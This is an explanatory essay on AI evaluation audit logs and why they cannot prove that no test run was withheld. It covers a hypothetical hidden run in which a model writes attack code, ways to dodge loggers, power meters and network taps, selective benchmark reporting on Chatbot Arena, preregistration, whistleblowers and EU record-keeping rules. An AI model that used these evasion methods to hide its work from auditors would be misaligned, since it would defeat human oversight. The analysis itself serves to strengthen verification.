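Calling a log "complete" may mean that nobody has removed an entry, which a consistency proof can show to anyone who saved an earlier tree head. It may also mean that everything that should have been logged was logged. No proof computed from the log can show this, because an event that was never logged has no effect on the hashes.

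### Two worlds, one log

Suppose that in world A, the developer does 999 runs and logs them all. In world B, it does 1,000 runs, sees the attack code in run 614, and submits only the other 999, numbered 1 to 999. In both worlds, it submits the same records in the same order and at the same times.

The log's software works only with the records it receives, so it builds the same tree with the same tree head whether or not other records were left out. In both cases, the timestamping authority signs the same hash, the witnesses countersign the same head, and every inclusion and consistency proof is valid.

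Any check of the log alone must therefore give the same result in both worlds. It can't flag the dishonest developer in world B without also wrongly flagging the honest one in world A. Checking entries at random doesn't help, because a check with a 30% chance of flagging the developer in one world has the same chance in the other. A stronger hash function wouldn't help either, because the developer in world B hasn't broken any cryptography.

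The argument applies only if nothing else in the log points to the missing run. Suppose the developer logged a plan for 1,000 numbered runs before testing began. In world B, one planned run would then have no result, and the auditor could ask why. To avoid this, the developer would have to do its riskiest tests outside the plan.

A pause between two entries is weaker evidence. Run 614 took some time, so the log in world B might have a ten-minute gap after run 613. But the log in world A could have the same gap because a machine needed restarting. And if the developer does many runs in parallel, the log in world B may have no gap at all.

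### Five ways to lose a run

An engineer could turn logging off before run 614 and back on afterwards. Test software often has a setting for this, for use in debugging, so it may take one line of configuration.

The run could also take place on another cluster. Someone could copy the checkpoint to machines that a research team uses for experiments, where the official recorder isn't installed. The recorder on the evaluation cluster would still work correctly and could produce a valid attestation of its own code, but the auditor can't use that attestation to learn what happened on other machines.

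Sometimes a team learns what a model can do without a formal evaluation run. An employee might try a few prompts by hand, get working attack code, and post a screenshot in a chat group whose messages disappear after a day. A court may later want to know what the team learned, but the evaluation log has no entry because the company doesn't call this kind of testing an evaluation.

Relabelling is harder to call dishonest. Suppose the developer's rules exclude pilot runs, which staff do to find faults in a new test. After run 614, the team notices the prompt was badly worded, decides the run was really a pilot, corrects the prompt and starts again. The team may be right about the prompt, but if staff can choose the label after seeing the result, they will probably find more faults in the tests that the model fails. The developer should label each run before it starts and log pilots too.

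Finally, the recorder may fail. A disk fills up or a network connection drops, and the transcript of run 614 never reaches the log. The log then looks the same as if somebody had left the run out on purpose, so a dishonest developer can plausibly blame a failure if an omitted run is discovered.

### Can an audit trail be "provably complete"?

Some designers promise more than a log can prove. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes "tamper-evident and provably complete audit trails" for the decisions of AI systems. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that expires after six months unless renewed. The draft covers systems already in use, but its completeness rule could equally apply to an evaluation log.

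Under that rule, auditors should be able to prove that they have received every record and not just a selection. The framework relies on four things:

1. inclusion proofs;
2. consistency proofs;
3. sequence numbers, so that a missing record leaves a gap;
4. external anchors, such as a copy of the tree head on a public blockchain.

The log from world B passes all four tests. The 999 records are in the tree, and nobody has removed any of them. Their numbers have no gap because run 614 never received a number, and the anchored tree head covers a tree that never contained the run.

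The rule therefore works only if every event gets a number and enters the log before anyone can withhold it. Kamimura lists an operator who omits unfavorable records among the threats the framework addresses. But that operator decides which events to submit, so the proof of completeness depends on the operator's honesty.

Kamimura is more careful in the more specific drafts. *A SCITT Profile for Verifiable Audit Trails in Algorithmic Trading* (July 2026) acknowledges that its mechanisms "do not provide absolute completeness guarantees". It adds heartbeats, which are regular entries that show the recorder is running. If someone switched off the recorder for a day, the missing heartbeats would reveal it. But heartbeats would not reveal a brief interruption between two entries, or a run on another cluster.

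The trading draft also warns that without external anchoring, a company could withhold events before it publishes a tree head. The company could still do this with anchoring, and an outsider could not tell from the anchored head that events were missing unless they already knew which events took place.

*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, which Kamimura last revised on October 24, 2026, has a more useful rule. It covers requests that an AI system may refuse. The system must log each request as an attempt before any safety check begins, and must later log exactly one outcome for it:

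attempts = refusals + generated answers + errors

Suppose the developer applied this rule to its evaluations. The log might contain 1,000 attempts, with 960 refusals, 30 generated answers and 10 errors. If an engineer saw attack code in run 614 and stopped the run without logging an outcome, the log would have only 999 outcomes, and the auditor would know which attempt to ask about. Without the rule, the aborted run might have left no entry.

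But if the developer logs neither the attempt nor its outcome, the log has 999 of each and the equation still holds. Kamimura says that the method can't detect an attempt that nobody logged, and that trusted hardware would not by itself prove that the system had logged every request. The October revision also replaced an earlier claim that logging attempts first "prevents" selective logging with the weaker claim that the rule makes some selective logging detectable.

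The same revision describes the wider framework as offering "completeness at anchor granularity", meaning that once the operator has anchored a batch of records, nobody can remove one unnoticed. This claim about removal is sound, but much weaker than "provably complete". As of October, Kamimura knew of no outside organization that had implemented the refusal records.

### What Wall Street's archives missed

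Finance provides the best evidence that companies leave records out of good archives. Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers to keep their business communications, but a system that archives company email can't archive a text from an employee's own phone.

In its release on enforcement results for fiscal year 2025, reproduced on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the SEC counted 95 actions since fiscal year 2022 against firms that had failed to keep such "off-channel" messages, with penalties totaling $2.3 billion. The firms included large broker-dealers that had been subject to the rule for decades.

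The SEC's order of January 13, 2025 against the brokerage Charles Schwab, quoted in an NYU Law database of enforcement actions, found that employees, "including at senior levels", had discussed business by text message and on services such as LinkedIn and Facebook Messenger. Schwab's own policies prohibited this. An AI developer could have an equally strict policy about logging evaluations, and its senior staff might not follow it either.

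In an earlier case, such a gap kept records from investigators. In September 2020, the SEC (2020) settled charges against JonesTrading, a California broker-dealer whose representatives had used their personal phones to text about the size of orders, the timing of trades and the prices of securities. According to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Slaps BD for Text Message Snafus* (2020), some of these texts were among the records SEC staff had requested from the firm in an unrelated investigation. The firm couldn't produce them because its systems had never received them, so write-once storage would not have helped.

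The SEC's current leadership thinks the agency should not have pursued many of the off-channel cases. The release argues that the 95 actions, along with 13 cases of other kinds, identified no direct harm to investors and brought them no benefit. It says the agency misallocated resources by putting the number of cases ahead of protecting investors.

That is a reasonable objection to the size of the penalties, and most of the employees were probably looking for convenience rather than trying to hide a crime. But the messages were still missing, and it is hard to know how much harm they would have revealed, since investigators can't read messages that no longer exist.

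The 95 actions show that a legal duty, a compliance department and the threat of a large fine were not enough to get everything into the archive. An AI developer that relies on staff to submit their own bad results should expect an even less complete record. The number of actions doesn't measure how often employees communicate off-channel, because it also depends on how hard the SEC was looking.

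### How much can a developer gain by hiding runs?

Selective reporting can mislead people even if none of the hidden results is alarming. Suppose a developer gives the same model the same test 20 times and logs only the best score. The scores vary by chance around the model's true average, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation.

If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the expected best of n scores is

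average + standard error × ∫ z · n · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(n−1) dz

The integral runs over all values of z, the number of standard errors above the average. φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the chance that a single score falls below z. The formula multiplies the chance that one score lands at z by the chance that all the others fall below it. There are n ways to choose which score is highest.

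For 20 runs, the integral is about 1.87. The table also gives the chance that at least one run reaches a score that a single run would reach only 5% of the time.

| Number of runs | Expected best, in standard errors above average | Chance of at least one "top 5%" score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 10% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 23% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 40% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 64% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 92% |

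For example, a model might refuse 90% of dangerous requests on average, while the developer's policy requires 95%. With 100 prompts per test, the standard error is 3 percentage points. The model has only a 6% chance of passing a single test, but if the developer runs the test 20 times, there is a 69% chance that at least one score will be 95% or higher. The developer can then log only a passing run, with its real transcript and an accurate timestamp, even though the model is no safer than before.

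Longer tests make this trick less effective. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.3 points, and the expected best of 20 scores is only about 90.6%.

Run 614 is a different problem because it is a single serious failure. Leaving it out raises the pass rate only from 99.9% to 100%, but if the public model failed at the same rate and received a million such requests a day, it would produce attack code about 1,000 times a day.

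### The private variants behind a public leaderboard

AI companies already choose which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The votes determine each model's score on a public leaderboard. Companies could also test unreleased models under code names, then publish the score of the one they preferred.

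The researchers collected about 5,800 of these comparisons between January and March 2025, along with the models' answers to questions about who had made them. They traced 27 private variants to Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Another 16 from Meta were on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images, which brought Meta's total to 43. Someone who read only the public leaderboard could not have counted the private variants.

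The version of Llama 4 that Meta did list was also disputed. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He also said he had had almost no involvement with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may not have seen this himself.

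Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, without telling the operators, to measure what a company gains from several attempts. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models from other companies or laboratories in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The operators, now called Arena, correctly replied that the scores of the identical copies were within the normal margin of error. The margins were roughly 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, the standard error is about 11 points, and the scores of two identical models will differ by 12 points on average, so a difference of 17 is unremarkable.

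But a company that may publish the higher of two scores also benefits from chance. With a standard error of 11 points, the best of 20 identical models would score about 20 points above their true level. Arena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The two estimates are consistent if the larger number of votes reduces the standard error to about 5 points.

Singh and colleagues also estimated the gain in a simulation, but the paper gives inconsistent figures of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, Arena objects that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. Arena also distinguishes luck from real differences in quality, and argues that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. That last argument is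 fair if the company then releases the winning model.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues call private testing an undisclosed privilege of a few companies. Arena says it published its policy in March 2024 and lets any company test as many variants as its capacity allows. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. Arena says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

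Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit each company to about three variants at a time. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena's policy as of April 30, still lets companies test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before testing ends. But once a test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score.

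Arena now marks a score as preliminary if it includes votes from before the model's release, until enough new votes arrive. This addresses the chance that the winning variant was just lucky, because the new votes played no part in choosing it. The label doesn't show how many other variants there were or how they scored.

A safety auditor could borrow the idea and repeat a test on the released model after the developer has logged its result. If the developer had picked the best of 20 scores, the new score would probably be lower. But a fresh test could easily miss a rare failure like run 614. If the model writes attack code once in every 1,000 attempts at that prompt, an auditor who tries it 100 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it.

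## What outside evidence could expose missing records?

An auditor looking for a run that the developer never logged has to compare the log with evidence the developer does not control, such as electricity meter readings, a supplier's invoice, another company's copy of the same events or an employee's memory. Most research on such comparisons concerns treaties between rival states, where the worry is training runs that last for months. Run 614 was a single test, so it is much harder to detect.

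### Counting chip-hours

Compute accounting compares the computing power a data center had available with the amount accounted for in the log. The usual unit is the chip-hour, one AI chip running for one hour. If few enough chip-hours are left over, the auditor can rule out a large hidden training run without knowing how those hours were used.

A cluster of 10,000 chips can supply 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. If the developer's log accounts for 6.9 million of them, the remaining 300,000 are enough for 150 unrecorded fine-tuning runs of 2,000 chip-hours each, or 30,000 unrecorded evaluations of 10 chip-hours each.

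A gap of 4% could easily be innocent, because chips break, wait for data or sit idle between jobs. The developer should therefore log crashed jobs and idle time as well, so that the auditor can compare them with the meter readings.

The method can still expose large training runs, because a run that needs a million chip-hours would not fit in this gap. But run 614 needs only 10 chip-hours, and no realistic improvement in record-keeping would make the gap that small. A developer could also use the whole gap every month and accumulate 3.6 million chip-hours in a year, so the auditor should add up the gaps instead of judging each month alone.

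Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied how states could check rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. They set smaller projects aside, partly because small violations can disappear in the margins of error. Counting the available chip-hours is fairly easy, for example with an electricity meter on each server's power supply and cameras to show that nobody bypasses it. It is harder to work out how many chip-hours the logged work needed:

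chip-hours explained = logged operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves, and it ranges from below 1% to about 90%. Suppose the developer reports 40%, which gives the 6.9 million chip-hours above. If it really reached 44%, the work took only about 6.3 million chip-hours and left another 600,000 for something else, twice the gap the auditor can see. Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor assume a high utilization to prevent this. An honest developer with slow code would then appear to be hiding work, so the auditor might have to help it speed up the code.

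### Reading the power meter

An auditor can't use a power meter to determine how much computation took place, because the same amount of energy can support very different amounts of computation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this on NVIDIA A100 chips. Even within one number format, some operations used twice as much energy as others, depending mostly on which numbers the chip multiplied. A developer could do its logged work with low-energy operations, let the auditor assume that work used more energy, and use the difference for hidden work.

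In the worst case, a meter alone could not rule out hidden computation equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity for the logged kind of work. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a simpler, faster number format. It fell to 0.059 with the fullest set of extra checks, which included repeating the logged work under the conditions the auditor observed. For the example cluster, that is about 425,000 chip-hours at full speed, which is more than the gap of 300,000. These figures are upper limits, but Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that would hide computation equal to at least 0.41 times that capacity from a meter alone.

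The pattern of power use over time may reveal more than the total. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and a meter can detect this rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which a meter for a whole facility detected at least 96% of large training runs when the operator did not try to hide them. Over a day, the meter still detected training at least 87% of the time when the operator used the best disguise. In small-scale training, that disguise also required 93–267% more computation to reach the same result.

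A probe can also monitor a single chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, first recorded the current that a chip drew while it was idle and while it answered prompts, then looked for departures from those recordings. The method reliably caught training that alternated with ordinary requests, provided the first recordings were complete and honestly made. But a cheat could make the monitor miss one kind of hidden training by adding about 90 seconds of training to the half-hour of recordings that set the alarm threshold.

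All this would help little with run 614, which was an evaluation rather than a training run. During an evaluation, the model answers prompts as it does for customers, so the chip's current would probably look much the same as in ordinary customer use.

### Hashing everything that crosses the cable

A developer that logs its own runs chooses what to submit. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes to remove that choice with network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. The system would work like this:

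1. Taps on the cables into and out of a group of AI servers hash all the traffic without interpreting it.
2. The taps sign the hashes and send them to both the developer and an outside verifier.
3. The developer stores the traffic and writes a manifest of what each stretch contains, such as a customer's request or a file download.
4. At any later time, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and demands the data behind them.
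5. The developer feeds the data into sealed computers in its own data center. These check the data against the hashes, repeat the computation and release only a short verdict.

If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the developer fails the challenge. An engineer could no longer hide run 614 by turning off a recorder, because the verifier would already have the hashes of its traffic. To hide the run, the developer would have to mislabel its traffic in the manifest, perhaps as a customer's request.

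The verifier would miss the lie unless it happened to challenge that stretch. If run 614 is one computation among a million, 3,000 random checks have only a 0.3% chance of hitting it. The hashes would be more useful once somebody knew where to look. If an employee said that something had happened on Tuesday morning, the verifier could demand all the traffic from that morning.

Cankaya designed the system for two states that don't trust each other's chips, with safeguards for both. A simple glass splitter sends the taps' output to each side, so the developer can recompute the hashes and confirm that the taps leak nothing else. The verifier's challenges enter the sealed area through a one-way link. The area contains at least three sets of computers, one that the developer trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party, and they must agree before any verdict leaves. Optionally,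 the verifier can fill a server's memory with random data and demand parts of it at short notice, to confirm that the server has no room for anything else.

The design depends heavily on physical security. Guards, cameras or sensors have to monitor who enters, which devices they touch and whether the cabling changes. The servers must also have no way to communicate except through the taps. Radio or power-line signals could bypass them, and Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold such leaks below kilobits per second than to stop them completely. That limit would prevent the theft of a large model, since sending 1 TB at one kilobit per second takes about 250 years. But a 10,000-character transcript would take 80 seconds, so a developer might still get the result of a secret test past the taps.

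Cankaya published the paper as a working draft to invite criticism, and the full system is still a design. Some of its parts are ordinary products. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 devices to tap and record traffic on its Frankfurt network. But Cankaya lists basic open questions, including how to install and power the taps securely and how to distinguish cheating from a technical fault. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that nobody can verify compliance with rules on data-center computations today, but that this would probably be possible after five years of serious effort.

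An auditor of a single company could probably start sooner with a simpler version. If the auditor is not worried about a hostile government tampering with chips, taps from a reputable supplier may be good enough.

### Clusters that nobody declared

Meters and taps cover only the buildings where they are installed. Baker and colleagues therefore treat hidden clusters as a separate problem from hidden uses of known clusters, and one of their main remedies is to track chips from the factory until they are destroyed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also favors tracking chips over searching for secret data centers, because the chip supply chain is narrow and developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many sites.

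*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let authorities compare the sales records of chip makers and distributors with the clusters that owners have declared. If a developer bought 12,000 chips and declared a cluster of 10,000, an inspector would ask about the other 2,000.

Satellites can spot large data centers by their size, heat and power lines, but *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) warns that searching for smaller sites becomes intractable. The research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI concentrated on sites large enough to confirm from public sources, so the other 85% of chips are not necessarily secret.

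*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site big enough for frontier training could perhaps stay hidden once it was running, but that satellites would be much more likely to detect its construction or maintenance.

A developer could hide run 614 without such measures. One H100 chip uses 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so three servers with eight chips each would use about as much power as 24 homes. No satellite would pick that out in a city, and an inspector could easily overlook the sale of 24 chips.

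### Numbering evaluations before they run

Another approach is for the developer to register the plan for each evaluation in a shared list before the test starts, when there is no result to hide. Each entry has a number and a date by which the result is due. Auditors and boards then refuse any evidence without a number, much as browsers refuse unlogged certificates. If evaluation 614 has no result by its due date, everyone with access to the list can see that.

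To get credit for passing a cyberattack test, the developer has to register the test before it knows the outcome, so a failure would leave a record too. It could evade this by running the test in secret first and registering it only if the model passes. The auditor could prevent that by supplying new prompts after the registration.

Researchers outside the company can register their tests before the model is available. For *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers registered their full protocol on March 25, 2026, including rules for which future models would count. They applied it to six models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI released afterward. A developer could also register its evaluation plan before training begins, but it could still test early checkpoints in secret.

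*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists a manuscript under review that proposes PREP-eval, a protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations.

Medicine has far more experience with study registries. ClinicalTrials.gov, a US registry that opened in 2000, held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024. Many researchers register a trial and then never report the results. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that ended between 2014 and 2017. Five years after completion, 19% had no results in any form, not even a conference abstract, and only 46% had results in the registry.

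Legal duties to report results seem to increase reporting. The California study compares its 46% with 77% for trials that had to report under US mandates, and suggests that such mandates work even when nobody enforces the fines. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, a study of trials of a class of diabetes drugs, found a wider gap. Sponsors posted results for 110 of the 124 completed trials with a legal duty to report, but only 177 of the other 687. The two groups probably differ in other ways, such as who paid for the trials, so the law may not explain the whole difference.

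*The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that most studies in the registry, including the earliest human trials of new drugs, are exempt from the US legal requirements. An AI registry should not exempt pilot runs in the same way.

Late registration is another weakness. *Towards monitoring of global health research* found that only 37% of 200 trials had registered before they began, while 38% had registered more than 60 days after. By then, researchers may have seen early data and can choose a measure of success that suits the results. A registry should also expose switched outcomes, where researchers register one measure and report another, but only if the entry predates the data. An AI developer, for instance, might register the share of dangerous requests its model refuses, then report the share of attacks that would have worked.

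An AI evaluation can finish within an hour, so even a one-day grace period for registering it would be too long. The evaluation machines could enforce the rule by starting a test only after they receive a trusted timestamp for its registration.

Researchers can also withhold results by claiming that a study is unfinished. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier work in which some completed trials stayed marked as "ongoing" to avoid disclosing the results. An AI registry should therefore count an evaluation as failed if its result is late, unless the developer can show the auditor what went wrong.

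Registration would be a nuisance for testers who improvise, because they don't know in advance which prompts they will try. They could instead register a session, such as two hours of free exploration by two named people on one checkpoint, and log everything that happens in it.

In medicine, researchers can count the registered trials whose results are missing. Nobody can count the unregistered ones, but many people outside the research team know about them, because a trial needs patients, doctors and a supply of the drug. An AI evaluation may involve no outsiders, since one engineer can run it alone.

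### Who else would know?

Other companies and the developer's own staff may have evidence of a run that the developer left out of its log.

| Source | Omissions it could reveal | Confidentiality cost | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills | Work on rented chips that the log does not explain | The size and timing of projects | What the chips did, and all work on the developer's own chips |
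| Outside evaluators' logs | Their own tests, if the developer's file leaves them out | Prompts and answers, some of them dangerous | Tests that staff ran internally |
| Interviews | Tests that staff remember but the log lacks | Possible leaks of trade secrets | Tests known only to people who are willing to lie |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate omissions, and who ordered them | Whatever the employee chooses to disclose | Tests whose few witnesses stay silent |

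Cloud companies usually bill by the chip-hour, so an auditor can compare the bill directly with the log. The auditor should get the bill from the provider, since a developer could edit its own copy. Baker and colleagues also suggest financial audits, which might turn up payments for chips or electricity that the log doesn't account for. They consider such audits only a supplement, because people can forge documents.

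An outside evaluator whose contract allows it can keep a hash chain of its own tests and give the auditor the latest hash and the number of entries. If the evaluator sent 400 prompts on June 3 and the developer's file shows 399, the auditor will know which day to ask about.

Baker and colleagues describe a way to question employees without exposing much information. An employee looks through the parts of the record that concern their own work on a secured computer. Representatives of the developer and the verifier guard the computer together without seeing the screen. The verifier takes away only a hash, to confirm that the employee saw the same record the auditor received. A tester might notice that Tuesday's run was missing even if they had not suspected that someone had hidden it. If all the relevant staff make visits of equal length, a whistleblower won't stand out.

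The more people know about an omission, the harder it is to keep secret. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 287 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 99.7%. With three people, it is 6%. The 2% is invented, and in practice colleagues influence one another. Hundreds of people would know about a secret training run, but perhaps only two or three would know about run 614. Baker and colleagues also warn that there could be fewer potential witnesses as AI takes over more of the engineering work.

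Rewards may persuade more people to come forward. The SEC, for example, awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023. To discourage false accusations, Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when someone can independently confirm the report. They also suggest that the developer and the verifier agree on what an employee may disclose. The agreement could allow a description of the violation but not copies of the model or its code.

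Someone who reports run 614 may have only a screenshot, which is easy to fake. The log can help even though the run isn't in it, because it contains the hash of every checkpoint. The auditor can demand the checkpoint that was in use that day, check its hash against the log and try the prompt from the screenshot several times. If the model writes the attack code, the developer will have to explain why its log has no such run.

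## Do AI laws require records that cannot be changed unnoticed?

A whistleblower's screenshot of run 614 is much stronger evidence if the developer has logged the run's checkpoints, and a law could require a reluctant developer to log them. The EU has detailed rules on AI records, and some require test results to be kept for ten years, but they do much less to stop a developer from rewriting those results during that time.

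### Logs of a system in use

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs have to help people spot risks and major modifications, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and oversee its operation. Article 12 lists specific contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognize faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the results.

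These are mainly records of what a finished system does. Run 614 took place before the release, so its records document how the developer built and tested the model. A recital to the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, also separates documentation of training and testing from automatic logs. Some guides apply Article 12 more broadly. For example, appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, connects it to tracking experiments and training data.

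The *Guía de registros* (2025) from Spain's AI agency, AESIA, quotes Article 19 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Companies that use the system have the same minimum. If a rejected job applicant sued after a year, the employer might already have lawfully deleted the log.

None of this applies yet. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for many high-risk systems. They now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and on August 2, 2028 for AI covered by product-safety laws.

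### Does Article 12 require cryptographic logs?

Article 12 of the EU AI Act has no wording on hashes, signatures or protection against alteration. OriginStamp, which sells timestamping services, concedes that the Act "does not mandate tamper-proof logging". Companies that sell compliance tools sometimes imply that it does require tamper-evident logs. A post on DEV Community, a site for programmers, promotes a free tool for checking compliance with the Act and says that audit logs "need to be AI-specific and tamper-evident".

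A company could therefore give its system the logging functions in Article 12 and store the logs in ordinary files that an administrator can edit. A regulator may still ask how the company protects those files, and a hash chain would be a good answer, though Article 12 doesn't require one.

### What the logging standard adds

Technical standards could fill this gap. If the EU's Official Journal cites a European standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. Two standards on logging are in preparation. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard devoted to AI system logs, and EN 18229-1 is a European standard that refers to it.

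*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and EN 18229-1 was out for comment. By November, the German standards body DIN listed the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, but the European version was still a final draft.

In standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. The draft that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for comment uses all three in its passages on integrity:

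- Logging "can include" checks that the data is accurate and complete and that nobody has tampered with it.
- Log entries "should" be recorded in a way that ensures their integrity over time.
- The organization "shall" identify its security and privacy requirements for protecting integrity.

The only firm duty of the three is to identify requirements, so a company has a lot of room to decide how strict the requirements are. It could decide that passwords and daily backups are enough.

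The company also chooses which events to log, based on risk, but the draft requires it to explain and justify in writing its criteria, the accuracy of its timestamps, and what happens if the log runs out of memory. This documentation would help an auditor. If the written criteria covered all failed tests, for example, the developer could hardly argue later that run 614 wasn't worth logging.

The draft's table of contents includes an entry on logging model development for audits, so the standard may be of some use for training records too. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, the company's own governance scheme determines who can read, write or delete logs, and outsiders get access only if they can guarantee the logs' confidentiality, integrity and availability. An auditor who suspects the company of rewriting its logs would need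 those guarantees from the company instead.

### Ten years for test results

The EU AI Act has stricter rules for development records. *Article 18* requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. *Annex IV* lists what this documentation must contain, including where the training data came from, how the provider tested the system, and "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons".

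A signature makes somebody answerable for the report, but Annex IV doesn't specify a digital signature or an independent timestamp, so the signer could still backdate the report. The wording also leaves unclear whether the responsible person has to sign the test logs or only the reports. If only the reports need signing, the head of evaluations could sign a summary that lists a test run as passed without having seen the transcript.

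Annex IV applies to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model like the one in run 614 is not automatically part of one. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and additional ones for the most advanced. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives August 2, 2026 as the date enforcement starts, or a year later for older models.

Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance. The rule most relevant to run 614 is in its chapter for the most advanced models, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Measure 10.1 requires developers to keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must provide it on request to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models.

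However, the developer might satisfy Measure 10.1 with a description rather than a transcript, such as a table of results and a few pages on method in which run 614 is a single line. The measure also contains no wording on protection against alteration.

The developer must also keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment, but it doesn't have to collect those records in one place until the AI Office asks for them. This saves some paperwork, but it also lets a dishonest company start assembling its account of the release after it knows what the AI Office is investigating.

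Serious incidents are different because the developer must report them to the AI Office. It must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days. It must also keep its own documentation for at least five years. If the developer later rewrites its account, the AI Office can compare the new version with the copies it already has, without any cryptography.

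### Protection from "unintended alterations"

Measure 1.3 of the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires developers to control their documentation for quality and integrity and protect it from "unintended alterations". Measure 1.1 requires them to keep earlier versions of that documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market.

The word "unintended" limits the rule. It covers disk errors and edits by a rogue engineer, which the company does not intend. But if the company's managers decide to change run 614 to a pass, the change is intended. The Spanish guide has the same limitation, since AESIA defines integrity as the absence of unauthorized changes, and managers can authorize a change. Both rules are written for an honest record keeper who needs protection from other people.

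Measure 1.3 may not cover run 614, because the chapter's recitals leave the additional documentation for the most advanced models to Measure 10.1, which covers the evaluation results. Still, Measures 1.1 and 1.3 together are the closest match to Rule 17a-4, the US rule on brokers' records.

| | Rule 17a-4 | Code of Practice, Measures 1.1 and 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | US broker-dealers, by law | Developers of general-purpose models that sign the Code |
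| Records | Required business records and communications | Model documentation and its earlier versions |
| Period | Depends on the record; at least three years for communications | Ten years after the model goes on the market |
| Protection | Write-once storage, or an audit trail that can recreate the original | Protection from "unintended alterations" |
| What an examiner can test | Whether the system blocks a change or recovers the original | Whether earlier versions exist |

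An official who asks for the documentation as it stood last March should receive a version, but can't tell whether the developer wrote it in March or last week. The AI Office could solve this by collecting a hash of the documentation when each model goes on the market.

### California and the states that followed

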